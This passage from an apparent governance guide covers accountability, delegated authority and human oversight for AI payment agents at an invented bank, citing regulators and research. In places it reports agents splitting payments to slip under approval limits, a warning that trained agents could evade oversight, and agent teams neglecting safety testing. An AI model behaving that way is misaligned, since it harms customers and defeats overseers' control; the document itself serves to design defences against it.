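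The head of payments is the best choice to answer for the payment agent, because she decides what the agent is for and is responsible for the service it could disrupt. In this example, she is Ruth Dallow, one of the bank's approved senior managers. The entry should also record that the chief operations officer still answers for the platform the agent runs on.

Naming a single person for each agent establishes who has to make decisions about it and be the first to explain them. If the entry named three people, each could reasonably assume that another was reading the weekly report. Several managers may still share legal responsibility, which an internal list cannot change.

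The bank should record who approved the agent separately from who owns it now. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard raises the case of a manager who approved a tool but was not responsible for how it performed afterwards. It also imagines a tool that tested well and made decisions far faster. The tool gave 95% of customers the same result as before but failed badly for the other 5%. The firm sees strong arguments that the manager who approved it was not personally culpable, but calls the matter "arguable". The approval record should therefore include the warnings as well as the test results.

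The daily owner watches the agent's results, deals with problems and asks for changes. At the invented bank this is Tom Perrin, who manages the payment repair team and reports to Dallow. A team mailbox or a committee cannot do this job because the owner has to notice during daily work when something looks odd.

### Joining the inventory to existing documents

Dallow's statement of responsibilities should mention that her area includes AI agents that repair and release payments. It should not list them individually, because the list will change often and the bank must send the regulator a revised statement after any significant change. The statement also has to make sense on its own, so it should not refer to the inventory. Instead, each inventory entry should cite the responsibility in the statement that covers the agent. The responsibilities map should show the same reporting line from Perrin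 to Dallow. If it shows Perrin reporting to the technology department, one of the two documents is wrong.

The bank's map of its payments service should use the same agent identifiers as the inventory. Otherwise an investigator may be unable to tell whether the "payment repair tool" on the map is the "exceptions agent" in the inventory.

If the bank has an EU subsidiary, the subsidiary must also keep the register of technology contracts that DORA requires. The contracts in the register do not match the agents in the inventory one to one. One contract with a model supplier may support ten agents, and one agent may depend on contracts for a model, a directory and a cloud service. Recording the contract numbers in each inventory entry lets the bank find every agent that a supplier's failure would affect.

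### Giving an agent its own identity and limited authority

An inventory shows who answers for an agent, but to show who authorised a particular action, the bank needs evidence from the systems that carried it out.

If the agent logs in with Perrin's username, the payment system will record that Perrin changed the bank code, and nobody will be able to tell his work from the agent's. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls this impersonation and recommends that agents act openly on a user's behalf. The access token, a digital pass that a system checks before it allows an action, then identifies both the person who delegated the authority and the agent using it.

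*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes recording which user authorized an agent by extending OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, which many websites already use for logins and permissions. The design has three tokens. The first identifies the user, and the second identifies the agent and can describe its capabilities and limits. The third is a delegation token that the user signs. It refers to the other two and states what the agent may do, and when that permission expires or where to check whether the user has revoked it. A service can check all three tokens before acting on the agent's request.

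A valid delegation token proves that someone with control of the user's signing key gave this agent this authority, and that nobody has altered the terms since. It does not prove that the user had the right to grant the authority, that the terms were sensible, or that anyone watched how the agent used it. South and colleagues also recognise that the service receiving the request may have to enforce the token's limits, so the token can be useless if that service fails to do so. They present a design and examples of its use, but no results from a working system.

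They also advise against relying on limits written in ordinary language, because a model may misread an instruction such as "do not touch sensitive accounts". Software can instead enforce a precise list of accounts and actions. A model can help turn the instruction into such a list, but a person should check it. They concede that people may miss subtle errors.

*Provable Authority* (2026) addresses whether whoever granted an agent's authority had the right to grant it. Its protocol checks the agent's authority against the same record that governs the organisation's human delegates. If Perrin may approve payments of up to £10,000, he cannot give an agent a limit of £50,000. The protocol checks a running total as well as each transaction. This would help with the agent described earlier that splits large payments to stay below an approval threshold, provided the bank sets the limit on that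 total low enough.

### When agents hand work to other agents

A chain becomes longer when one agent relies on another. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) describes how an institution may delegate to an agent that relies on a model, a data provider and other agents, each with its own suppliers. For Gong, the governance question is then whether every economically important step stayed within the authority the institution originally gave.

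Each hand-off needs its own record of who granted the authority, to which agent, for what and until when. An agent should never pass on more authority than it has. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of research, describes credentials that enforce this limit cryptographically. It also describes a system in which a firm can cancel a single grant of authority. If two departments use the same lookup agent and one withdraws its permission, the other can still use the agent.

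South and colleagues suggest that the receiving agent should reply with a structured statement of the actions it has interpreted as permitted, which the first agent or the user approves before work begins. This can expose a misunderstanding early. But if the first agent approves the statement, the firm is relying on one model to check another model's interpretation, so a fixed software check is preferable for anything that moves money.

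Every step in handling a customer's order should also carry the same trace number, which the bank's systems assign when the order arrives. Each agent, tool and supplier copies the number into its log. Without it, an investigator has to match records by time and amount, which is hard when the agent handles 20 payments a minute. The number connects the records but does not make them true or complete, and an agent can still leave a step out of its log.

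### What a signed payment mandate proves

When a customer's own agent makes a purchase, the bank also needs evidence of what the customer authorised. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) provides this evidence through mandates, which are digitally signed permissions to buy and pay. Google has contributed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, a standards body, where a group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa is developing specifications for purchases that agents start.

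AP2's specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, covers purchases made with the customer present or absent. If the customer is present, they see the final purchase and sign a mandate for it. If they will be absent, they first sign an "open" mandate that sets conditions, such as a maximum price, and names the agent's cryptographic key. The agent later signs a "closed" mandate for a specific purchase. The merchant checks the purchase mandate, and the firms handling the payment check the payment mandate. The consent screen must run on software without a language model, so that no agent can misdescribe what the customer is signing.

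If all the checks succeed, the mandates and their receipts are good evidence that the agent had permission to make this payment under these conditions. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of AP2, points out that the checks do not establish that the conditions match what the customer wanted. For example, a customer might ask for "a cheap flight to Rome", and then sign without reading when the agent turns this into a limit of £400. A £390 flight would then pass every check, even if the customer had wanted to spend much less.

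AP2 version 0.2 also does not cover one shopping agent passing a mandate to another, or specify how long anyone must keep the evidence. It deals with purchases from merchants, so the invented bank could not use it as it stands to repair rejected payments, but the bank could borrow the idea of tying each release to a signed permission with an amount and an expiry date.

### Where the chain usually breaks

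Firms often create one service account for several programs because it is quicker. When agents share an account, the account doesn't show which one acted, and cancelling it to stop one agent also stops the others. Each agent needs its own credentials, and the bank should replace any that more than one agent has used.

An agent may use sub-agents that the bank has not recorded, such as a helper that its supplier added last month or temporary copies of itself that it starts to speed up the work. At a three-day workshop, 30 experts identified this kind of fragmented supply chain as a major obstacle to assigning responsibility (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026, in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*). The bank can require its systems to reject requests from any agent without an inventory number, so that a request from an unrecorded sub-agent causes a visible error. Temporary copies can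 share an inventory entry if each has its own identifier in the logs.

When a supplier updates a model it hosts without announcing the change, the bank's inventory may still look right because the product name is the same. If the supplier includes a version in each reply, the bank's software should compare it with the version in the inventory. Otherwise, the bank should rerun a fixed set of test payments every day to detect changes.

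Jenkins and colleagues note that a supervisor may see only an agent's final output, while another company controls the logs of the earlier steps. If a supplier withholds these logs, the bank can still record everything that passes between their systems. This record will show what the bank sent and what came back, but not which sub-agent produced the answer.

**Owners who have left.** If Perrin resigns, an inventory connected to staff records lets the bank make sure that someone accepts each of his agents in writing before he leaves. The bank should also check whether the authority he granted ends with his employment. If it does, the agents may stop without warning, and if it continues, they will be acting for somebody who no longer works there. His successor should review the agents and issue new permissions rather than inherit the old ones automatically.

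The same workshop report also mentions that software documentation tends to go out of date. Inventories will too if people have to update them by hand. Systems should record facts such as versions, credentials and tools, and people should write each agent's purpose and accept ownership.

### Contract terms for the supplier breaks

A firm cannot fix hidden updates, sub-agents or logs on its own, so it needs its suppliers to commit to specific terms. The notice periods and response times below are suggestions.

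| Problem | Term to agree | How the bank can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced model updates | The supplier states the exact version, gives 30 days' notice of changes and keeps the old version available during testing. Urgent security fixes need immediate notice. | Compare the version in each reply with the inventory |
| Unrecorded sub-agents | The supplier lists every agent and subcontractor that handles the bank's work, gets consent before adding one and imposes the same limits on it. | Compare the list with the agents that appear in the logs |
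| Withheld logs | The supplier records the bank's trace number and delivers the logs for any action within 24 hours, in a readable format, including after the contract ends. | Ask for the logs of one ordinary payment every quarter |
| Slow help after an incident | The supplier provides a contact at all hours and helps to investigate at a price agreed in advance. | Call the contact during an exercise |
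| Claims that nobody can verify | The bank, its auditors and its supervisors may inspect the relevant systems and records. | Use the right at least once |

DORA already requires some of these. If a supplier supports a critical or important function, the contract must include rights of access, inspection and audit, and the supplier must report developments that could materially affect its service. But a supplier could argue that a routine model update is not such a development, so the contract should mention updates explicitly.

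A large AI company may refuse to change its standard terms for one bank. The Bank of England's consortium heard that the supply of AI models and computing power is concentrated, with limited alternatives, although this came from a survey of the workshop members' own professional network. If the bank cannot get logs or notice of updates, it can still use the supplier for work that is easy to check, such as letting the agent propose repairs but not release payments. The inventory should record the missing term and the reason for the tighter limit, so that nobody later relaxes the limit without knowing its purpose.

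### The ARIA proposal for groups of agents

Even when every agent has an owner, there may be no one who answers for what the agents do together. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026), from the AI laboratory of the Spanish bank Santander, proposes addressing this with ARIA, a design that adds controls over the whole group to those on each agent. The smallest version includes an agent registry, a table of what each agent may do, and a map of how the agents depend on one another through shared data, tools, models and delegated work. It also includes monitoring of the group's results, a plan for restricting misbehaving agents in stages, and regular exercises to keep human supervisors competent.

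One of two simulations shows why someone should answer for agents' combined results as well as for each agent. It had 200 simple automated lenders and two equally creditworthy groups of applicants, one of which had sparser credit records that made its members harder to assess. Every lender followed its own rule of treating applicants with the same score alike, but the gap in approval rates between the groups grew from 5 to 41 percentage points. The gap stayed at about 5 points when the simulation included a control that monitored the overall gap and restricted the most cautious lenders.

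The simulation shows that individually compliant agents can together produce an unacceptable result. It is weak evidence of how often this happens in banks, because the lenders were fixed formulas rather than language models and the control had instant access to the true gap, which a real bank would not have. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues call their work a research agenda and state that it is not evidence that Santander uses such a system.

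They argue that it is impractical to check every possible sequence of decisions for outcomes that no agent is responsible for, because the general problem is extremely hard to compute. They would instead assign responsibility in advance, following the three lines of defence, with the board and senior managers remaining accountable. This is sensible, but some of their assignments are too broad to show who answers for each agent. They make "board and senior management" accountable for policy, and the "chief risk officer or risk committee" for monitoring the group. A bank that adopts ARIA should replace each of these with one person's name.

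### What naming a safety lead achieved

Agents may also leave problems for one another. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams in which a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents. They tested five of Anthropic's Claude models, with about 30 runs for each arrangement, and all the agents in a team used the same model.

One task was to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions required it to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. The agents could not meet both requirements, so they had to choose how much safety to give up. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, software built by teams of agents caught a share of cases about 59 percentage points lower than software built by a single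 agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, and 5 or less for the other two models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. A bank therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from the model's general ability or its performance on another task.

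Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which group members leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished system, and less likely to fix harm when they found it. After the researchers accounted statistically for testing, finding and fixing problems, the single agent's average advantage fell from 24 points to 4. This explanation worked much less well for the news task. It also relies on another AI model's reading of the agents' transcripts, and the researchers observed these behaviours rather than assigning them at random.

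They then tried several remedies. In one, the manager named a coding agent as safety lead, made it responsible for the safety of the whole system and let it change any part. This raised the sepsis score by an average of 26 points across the five models compared with an ordinary team, but the gain ranged from 79 points for Mythos Preview to none for Opus 4.1. On the news task, the average gain was only 1.5 points, too small to distinguish from chance. The most reliable remedy combined the lead with a written safety specification from the manager agent. It raised the score by 32 points on the sepsis task and 8.5 on the news task. Telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety did not close the sepsis gap, nor did telling agents to refer concerns to the manager.

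The study gives a bank good reason to have one agent, or preferably an ordinary software check, verify the complete result, although it did not involve financial work, other companies' models or human safety leads. At the invented bank, one agent could confirm that a repaired code has the right format and another that the code exists, without either checking that the money is going to the right person. Whatever checks the complete payment needs the power to hold it. The inventory should also name the person who receives its warnings, because an agent titled safety lead cannot answer to a regulator.

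### The full chain for one payment

Suppose a customer orders a payment of £4,000 with two digits of the bank code swapped. The payment agent asks a second agent, which a supplier runs, to look up the correct code. It then repairs and releases the payment. The bank's records should contain these links:

| Link | What the records show |
|---|---|
| Payment | £4,000 released at 10:02:14 under trace number P-20417 |
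| Credential | The payment system accepted the instruction from credential RA-01, which only the payment agent holds |
| Agent | Version 12 of RA-01's inventory entry, with the model version that was running at the time |
| Hand-off | RA-01 gave lookup agent LA-02 permission to read the code directory for this payment only, for one minute. The supplier's log has the same trace number. |
| Review | None. The payment met the conditions for release without referral. |
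| Agent's authority | Tom Perrin authorised RA-01 on 1 October to repair and release payments of up to £10,000 until 31 December |
| Perrin's authority | Ruth Dallow authorised Perrin in writing on 28 September to give agents permissions within limits she had set |
| Approval of the limits | Dallow approved release without review for payments that met set conditions, after seeing the test results attached to her decision |
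| Senior manager | Dallow's statement of responsibilities covers payment operations, including AI agents |

Nobody reviewed this payment before it was sent, and the chain shows no review. The chain leads to Perrin and Dallow because they decided what the agent could do without asking for approval.

### Testing the chain backwards and forwards

In the backward test, a tester starts with a payment and tries to trace it to a person. The tester should come from risk or audit and should not have helped build the agent. They take the reference from a customer's statement, find the trace number, and follow the links to Dallow using only records. If they have to ask an engineer which agent used a credential, the test has failed at that link, even if the engineer knows the answer. They should also check that each document was in force at 10:02 on the day of the payment, so a permission that Perrin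 signed the following week does not count.

Software can check all 12,000 daily payments for missing links. People then need to examine a sample to see whether the records make sense, and a small sample can miss faults. If 2% of the chains have a fault that only a person would notice, a random sample of 30 payments has about a 55% chance of containing none of them. With 150 payments, the chance falls to about 5%. The bank should deliberately add some difficult cases, such as payments made just after a model update, during Perrin's holiday or with the help of a supplier's agent.

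In the forward test, the tester starts with Dallow's statement of responsibilities and tries to trace every agent in her area. The tester lists her services, finds the agents that the inventory links to them, and compares those agents with sources that do not depend on the inventory, such as the list of active credentials, suppliers' invoices and records of network traffic.

Suppose the inventory lists three agents under Dallow, but the access system shows five active machine credentials for the payments service and its data. Three belong to the listed agents. One belongs to an ordinary script that runs overnight, which needs an owner but is not an agent. The last belongs to an agent that an engineer built in the spring to clear a backlog and never switched off. The backward test would probably have missed this agent, because it has not released a payment since May.

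An agent that uses an employee's login would not appear among the machine credentials. To find one, the tester can look for staff accounts that are active through the night or complete tasks faster than anyone could type. For agents inside a supplier's system, the tester has to compare the supplier's list with its logs.

Finally, the tester asks Dallow what each of her agents may do without approval and when she last reviewed those limits. Her answers should match the inventory. If she has never heard of the lookup agent, a document with her name on it is little evidence that she is in charge. The bank should repeat both tests after a change of owner, supplier or model, and after any reorganisation that moves a service to a different senior manager.

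## Choosing which actions a person must be able to stop

Ruth Dallow allowed the invented bank's agent to release most payments without human approval. To defend that decision, she needs a reason for each type of action the agent takes. The agent might look up a bank code or send £4,000 to an account the customer has never paid, but only the payment can lose the customer's money. A single rule for the whole agent would be too strict for the lookup or too loose for the payment.

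Cao (2026), in *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions*, advises banks to establish what an agent may do, what its errors could lead to and who can intervene. The answers depend on the action, so a bank should sort the agent's actions before choosing how to oversee them.

### Sorting an agent's actions

The bank can draw up a first list of action types from the permissions and tools in the agent's inventory entry. It then has to answer four questions about each type.

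**Which service does it affect?** The bank's map of its important business services should answer this, including for indirect effects.

An action is reversible in practice only if the bank can restore the earlier state on its own and soon enough to prevent harm. For example, a bank can correct a wrong address in its own records. But once an instant payment has gone to the wrong account, the bank usually can't take the money back. It can ask the receiving bank to return the money, but the recipient may already have spent it. If the bank compensates the customer from its own funds, the bank bears the loss instead.

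The bank should estimate the harm from a run of errors as well as from a single one. A mistake in one payment may cost £4,000, but repeating it 20 times a minute could cost £80,000 every minute. A single action can also have lasting effects. If the agent saves the wrong code for a customer's future payments, it can misdirect money every month.

**Could a person judge the action in time?** A reviewer can often tell whether a changed account number is plausible by looking at the customer's earlier payments, but this may take a few minutes, and nobody can do it for a payment that leaves in three seconds. More time would not help much if the reviewer had only the agent's own explanation to go on.

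In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research on agents, Zhu and Cai (2026) similarly classify agents by the authority people delegate to them, by how long their goals, memory and credentials persist, and by how directly they affect the world, from a simulation that someone can reset to shared systems where effects are hard to reverse. They treat these as separate dimensions and warn against ranking agents on a single scale of autonomy, since a weak model with broad credentials can be more dangerous than a strong one that can only make recommendations.

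Zhu and Cai also found stronger evidence for agents' ability to act than for checking their work and recovering from their errors. Researchers often test checking and recovery only in settings they can reset. A bank should therefore be careful about removing a reviewer because an agent did well in a test environment. If every mistake disappears when the test ends, the results give some evidence of how often the agent errs, but very little of what the bank could do after a real error. However, Zhu and Cai's paper is a critical review of selected work and does not measure how common the problem is.

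### Approval before each action

Approval is the only form of oversight that lets a person use judgement to stop a particular payment before it leaves. The reviewer can use knowledge that no rule contains, such as a customer's mention on the phone that morning that they were changing suppliers. Approval suits actions that are serious, hard to reverse and few enough for reviewers to consider properly.

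Its main weakness is volume. The bank's six reviewers share 1,200 payments a day, which gives them about two minutes for each. If they took five minutes, they would finish 504 and leave 696 for the next day. A manager who sees that backlog will probably ask them to go faster, and the approvals will then mean less. The bank has to test how often reviewers catch errors at the pace they really work.

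Approval also depends on which cases reach the reviewer. The invented bank's agent decides which payments to refer, so a payment that it wrongly classifies as safe never reaches the team. Nannini and colleagues also warn that reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding it for results, could produce agents that evade oversight. Ordinary software outside the agent should apply the conditions for referral.

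### Live monitoring with the power to halt

A person who monitors the agent live looks at its work as a whole and can stop the agent. They might see how many payments it makes each minute, what share go to accounts that customers have never paid before, and what share other banks return. One person can watch thousands of payments this way and may notice a pattern they couldn't see in any single payment.

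Live monitoring usually protects the next payment rather than the one that went wrong. It fails if the bad payments look normal in aggregate, if the alarm goes to someone without the authority to act, or if the person who receives it hesitates because a false alarm would be embarrassing. Zhu and Cai warn against treating "an available takeover button as proof of effective control". The bank has to rehearse stopping payments to know whether the control works.

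Stopping an agent can also do harm. In February 2026, members of the Bank of England's AI Consortium questioned whether a kill switch that shut off a faulty system might also impede payments across the financial system. They also discussed how agents leave less time for decisions, which makes it harder to escalate a problem before it spreads. Even so, Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, called in September for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*).

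### Review afterwards

A reviewer who checks actions after they happen can take as long as necessary, gather evidence from several systems and compare this week's results with last month's. Later review is therefore good at finding slow or subtle faults, and it doesn't delay the service. It may be enough for actions that the bank can undo. For example, if an agent tidies address records, the bank can reasonably check a sample each week and correct any errors, provided it doesn't post anything important to the wrong address in the meantime.

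Later review cannot be enough for irreversible payments because it starts after the last chance to prevent the loss. Suppose a fault begins when the bank opens and a reviewer finds it the next morning. By then, 10,800 payments worth £43.2 million have left without anyone looking at them. The review is still worth doing because it may help the bank recover some of the money, prevent a second day of losses, and find errors that every earlier control missed.

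### Fixed limits enforced by software

Ordinary software can block any payment over £10,000, any change to more than two digits, or any release outside working hours. It checks every action within milliseconds, does not get tired and is fairly easy to test. The limits have to be in the payment system, not just in the agent's instructions. Nannini and colleagues likewise want providers to minimise an agent's access rights through controls outside the generative model. Some members of the Bank of England's consortium thought predefined circuit breakers, which halt a system when it crosses a threshold, might be appropriate for certain higher-risk uses.

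Fixed limits cover only what somebody thought of in advance. A £10,000 limit allows a £4,000 payment to the wrong person, and it allows a larger payment that the agent has split into parts below the limit. DFSA recommends asking whether a firm controls intended outcomes as well as permitted actions. At the invented bank, the intended outcome is that the money reaches the person the customer meant to pay, which a size limit cannot check. Limits also go out of date as the business changes, and people may raise them one at a time to clear a backlog until they no longer restrict anything.

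### The intervention window

The intervention window is the time from when a person could first know of an action until it can no longer be undone. A person can stop the action only if the window is longer than the time they need to notice the problem, decide what to do and make the decision take effect. If the agent repairs a payment and releases it three seconds later, the window is at most three seconds, which is too short for anyone to stop the payment.

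They can still stop later ones. The bank can calculate how many actions get through before the stop works, which is its exposure:

**Exposure = action rate × (time to detect + time to decide + time to take effect)**

Suppose the agent starts sending every payment to the wrong account, and the bank takes nine minutes to detect this and another three to decide and stop it. At 20 payments a minute for 12 minutes, the exposure is 240 payments, or £960,000 at an average of £4,000 each. This includes payments the agent refers to reviewers, on the cautious assumption that the reviewers would approve them.

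The nine minutes run from the first wrong payment until payments stop leaving. Counting from the first alarm would leave out the time when nobody knew about the error. Firms may still want to count that way because their systems record alarms automatically. Payments may also continue to leave after someone presses the button to stop them, and the count includes that time.

A fault that affects fewer payments may not cost much less. If only one payment in 20 is wrong, the pattern is harder to see, and detection might take three hours. With three more minutes to decide and stop, the agent would release 3,660 payments, 183 of them wrong, at a cost of £732,000. The bank would also have to identify the 183 wrong payments.

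The formula assumes a steady rate, but an agent can speed up. If a fault makes it release 100 payments a minute, it would release 1,200 payments worth £4.8 million in the same 12 minutes. The bank should therefore enforce a maximum payment rate in software, because otherwise it cannot rely on the estimate.

### How a hold or a cap changes the result

A holding period keeps a repaired payment in a queue before it leaves, which lengthens the intervention window. If the hold is shorter than the bank's response time, the exposure is the action rate multiplied by the difference. With a 10-minute hold and a 12-minute response, only 40 payments, worth £160,000, leave during the two-minute gap. With a 15-minute hold, none leave.

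The 15-minute hold works only under two conditions. The stop has to freeze the queue as well as the agent, because otherwise the 240 waiting payments will go out on schedule. The bank also has to be able to detect the fault while the payments are waiting, for example by comparing each account with the customer's earlier payments or asking the receiving bank whether the name matches. If the bank learns of errors only when customers complain that money has not arrived, the hold delays the complaints as much as the payments, and the exposure stays the same.

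A hold does little to make up for slow detection. In the three-hour example, a 15-minute hold reduces the number of wrong payments from 183 to 168. It would also keep 300 payments worth £1.2 million waiting at any time. But these payments are already late because the system rejected them, and 15 minutes is a small part of the bank's four-hour impact tolerance.

A value cap limits the size of the payments the agent may release alone. Suppose that 13 of the 20 payments each minute are for £5,000 or less and average £2,000. If the bank sends all larger payments to a reviewer, and none of those leave before the stop, the exposure falls to 156 payments worth £312,000. The other seven payments a minute come to 4,200 a day, which would need 21 reviewers at the current pace. The cap reduces the possible loss mainly by creating work for reviewers, and if the bank doesn't hire enough of them, payments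 will pile up or be approved hastily.

A cap on the total value released each minute has to be higher than the normal £80,000 to avoid interrupting ordinary business, so it doesn't limit losses from a fault at the normal rate. It does help against a sudden surge, where a cap of £100,000 a minute would limit the £4.8 million loss to £1.2 million.

| Situation | Payments released before the stop | Value |
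|---|---|---|
| Normal rate, 12 minutes to stop | 240 | £960,000 |
| Detection in four minutes instead of nine | 140 | £560,000 |
| Ten-minute hold | 40 | £160,000 |
| 15-minute hold | 0 | £0 |
| Payments over £5,000 need approval | 156 | £312,000 |
| Surge to 100 payments a minute | 1,200 | £4.8 million |
| Same surge with a cap of £100,000 a minute | 300 | £1.2 million |

Dallow can use these figures to state how much the bank is prepared to lose before a person can act. If she sets that limit at £200,000, the bank needs a hold of at least ten minutes or a much faster response. She should record the limit, the reason for it and the measured times behind it. The nine minutes have to come from a test, since staff are likely to guess too low.

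### Matching oversight to each action

Every action should have software limits. If one wrong action would do serious harm that the bank cannot undo, a person should approve it first. If the bank could tolerate one error but not hundreds, live monitoring with a hold or cap may be enough. If an action is easy to undo, later review can be the main human check, and it is a useful addition for all other actions.

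Sometimes a person can't judge a serious action in time, and waiting is also dangerous. An agent that defends the bank's network may find an infected server at three in the morning. DFSA describes AI-enabled attacks as leaving less time to respond, so waking someone for permission could let the attack spread. The bank can let the agent take a reversible step, such as disconnecting the server, and require approval to erase it. A payment agent that suspects fraud can hold a payment without permission but should not cancel it. Disconnecting a server that runs payments still disrupts the service, so the bank should decide in advance which servers the agent may disconnect alone.

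If neither a person nor a reversible first step can make the action safe enough, the agent should not have permission to take it. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) suggested in its June 2026 consultation that boards could prohibit some uses of AI, such as fully automated decision-making in critical business areas. A board that does this has to define what counts as a decision, since even removing a space from a bank code could count as one. The FSB also said that controls should be proportionate to a use's importance and risk, and described banks that "certify" an agent for use within defined boundaries. The FSB published its final report in October, according to the Bank of Japan's notice *金融安定理事会による最終報告書「AIの責任ある導入に関する健全な実務慣行」の公表について* (2026), so boards should take their wording from that version.

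The payment agent's actions could be sorted like this. All of them affect the outgoing payments service, though the lookup does so only indirectly.

| Action | Can the bank undo it? | Possible harm | Could a person judge it in time? | Main oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a bank code | Nothing to undo | None until the agent uses the code | No need | Limits on what the agent can read, with a sample reviewed later |
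| Remove a space from a code and release the payment | Not reliably | Small for one payment, large if a fault repeats | Only the overall pattern | Software check that nothing else changed, plus live monitoring |
| Change digits and release to an account the customer has paid before | Not reliably | Money goes to the wrong one of the customer's usual payees | Yes, during a hold | 15-minute hold with live monitoring |
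| Change digits and release to an account new to the customer | Not reliably | Money goes to a stranger | Yes, with the payment history and a few minutes | Approval first |
| Save a corrected code for future payments | Yes, until the next payment | The same error every month | Yes | Review before the code is next used |
| Change a setting in the payment system | Usually, but not its effects on payments already sent | Disruption of the whole service | Yes | Approval through the bank's change process |

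In payment P-20417, which was traced back to Perrin and Dallow, the agent corrected two swapped digits and immediately released £4,000. Under this scheme, the bank would have held the payment for 15 minutes if the customer had paid that account before, and sent it to a reviewer if not. Dallow's existing conditions required neither. They may still have been reasonable, but she should be able to explain them.

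Under the scheme, reviewers would also see fewer than half as many payments as they do now, and software would choose those payments by risk instead of leaving the choice to the agent. If 500 payments a day go to accounts that are new to the customer, the team would have about five minutes for each.

### The case that human review cannot scale

In late 2025, the Bank of England held three roundtables on obstacles to adopting AI: one for challenger banks and larger banks focused on the UK, one for global banks whose failure could threaten the financial system, and one for insurers. Participants said that the rise of AI agents challenged the idea of a "human in the loop", a person who takes part in each decision. Several wanted risk management to emphasize testing, monitoring and guardrails around the outcomes of whole AI systems more. They also doubted that firms could keep validating models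 mainly by understanding how inputs become outputs.

The deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, went further at the European Central Bank's Sintra forum on 30 June 2026. Discussing agents that trade in financial markets or shop and pay for customers, she said that relying on a human in the loop for every agent action was "unlikely to be realistic" and that more sophisticated governance and accountability frameworks might be needed. She noted that the existing frameworks were not designed for autonomous agents.

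The invented bank's staffing figures support her argument. The bank would need 60 reviewers to approve all 12,000 daily payments at the present pace, and 143 if each review took five minutes. With 143, it could reasonably have them repair the payments themselves instead. Even then, reviewers who approve steps one at a time could miss their combined effect, as with the split payments.

A more serious argument is that universal approval could make oversight worse. Reviewers who spend time on a missing space have less time for a changed account number, and after seeing hundreds of correct payments in a row, they learn to expect the next one to be correct. The bank would have a signature for every payment but would scrutinize the dangerous ones less. Automated checks can examine every payment in the same way throughout the day.

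The roundtables are weak evidence for this. The Bank's summary doesn't name the participants or report any error rates, and firms have an obvious interest in cheaper oversight. Members of the Bank of England's consortium expressed similar views, which are also opinion. They said human review could come under increasing strain as firms move agents from back offices to market-facing work, and one thought errors might become so numerous and varied that people would struggle to detect them. To establish the case, a firm would have to give reviewers and automated monitors the same payments, including errors that neither had seen before, and compare how many each caught, how long they took and how many false alarms they raised. It would also need to know whether the monitor misses the same errors as the agent, because if so the monitor would add little protection.

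### The case for keeping a person

Breeden's claim was about every action, so it is consistent with the view that some decisions still need a person. An unusual payment may be what the customer wants or may result from a fraudster's instructions, and the relevant facts may not be in any database. A person can phone the customer, doubt the answer, refuse to proceed, and later explain the decision and be held accountable for it. If the harm would be severe and permanent, even a fairly small chance that a person will notice a problem may justify the delay.

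Regulators appear to accept this for their own work. According to Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* (2026), the Mills Review recommends that the FCA develop its own supervisory AI as far as the approver role but not the observer role, with human supervisors remaining responsible for key decisions. Technology Record's *Agentic AI marks new operational phase for financial services* includes a description of the Bank of England's approach as "a copilot, not an autopilot", with a human "somewhere in the loop". These examples show a preference but don't settle the matter for payments, because a supervisor deciding whether to authorise a firm can spend far longer on the case than a bank can spend on each of 12,000 payments. The phrase "somewhere in the loop" is also too vague to establish who could stop which actions.

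The strongest argument on this side is that a bank that replaces reviewers with monitors must still show who answers for what the monitors miss. Suppose Dallow replaces her six reviewers with software that raises an alarm when more than 5% of payments go to accounts new to the customer. Somebody chose that measure and set the threshold at 5% instead of 2%, and somebody else should have tested it. Unlike a reviewer's mistake, which misses one payment, a badly chosen threshold affects every payment until someone changes it. The people who made these decisions may have done so months before the incident, and their names may not be in the payment records.

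If the monitor is an AI model, somebody has to check it too. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* (2026) interprets the June consultation as a move towards AI monitors, shaped by what human review can achieve at scale. However, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. Its earlier *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* examined how oversight might degrade. The monitor should at least compare the payment with independent records. Zhu and Cai advise against simply asking the model that did the work whether it succeeded. The bank should also retest the monitor whenever the monitor or the agent changes.

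The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) partly supports both sides. In November, the committee concluded from recent incidents that agents are more likely to act in ways that developers and users did not intend as they take on complex tasks with limited human involvement. It called for robust access controls, monitoring and rigorous testing, but did not ask for a person to approve each action.

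To justify human review, a firm would need evidence that reviewers improve outcomes. It could count how often they refuse a payment, how often the refusal is correct, and how many of the correctly refused payments the automated checks had missed. If reviewers approve 99.9% of payments and most of their refusals are false alarms, the firm has a named reviewer on record but little protection. A low refusal rate alone does not show that reviewers are failing, because the agent may have made few errors.

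The firms and Breeden have the better case on how many actions people can approve, but their opponents have the better case on who answers for the result, and nothing in Breeden's speech contradicts them on that point. Official work may eventually give firms clearer rules. The FCA plans a framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). Breeden noted that the Treasury intends to consult on how payment services regulation should adapt to payments by agents.

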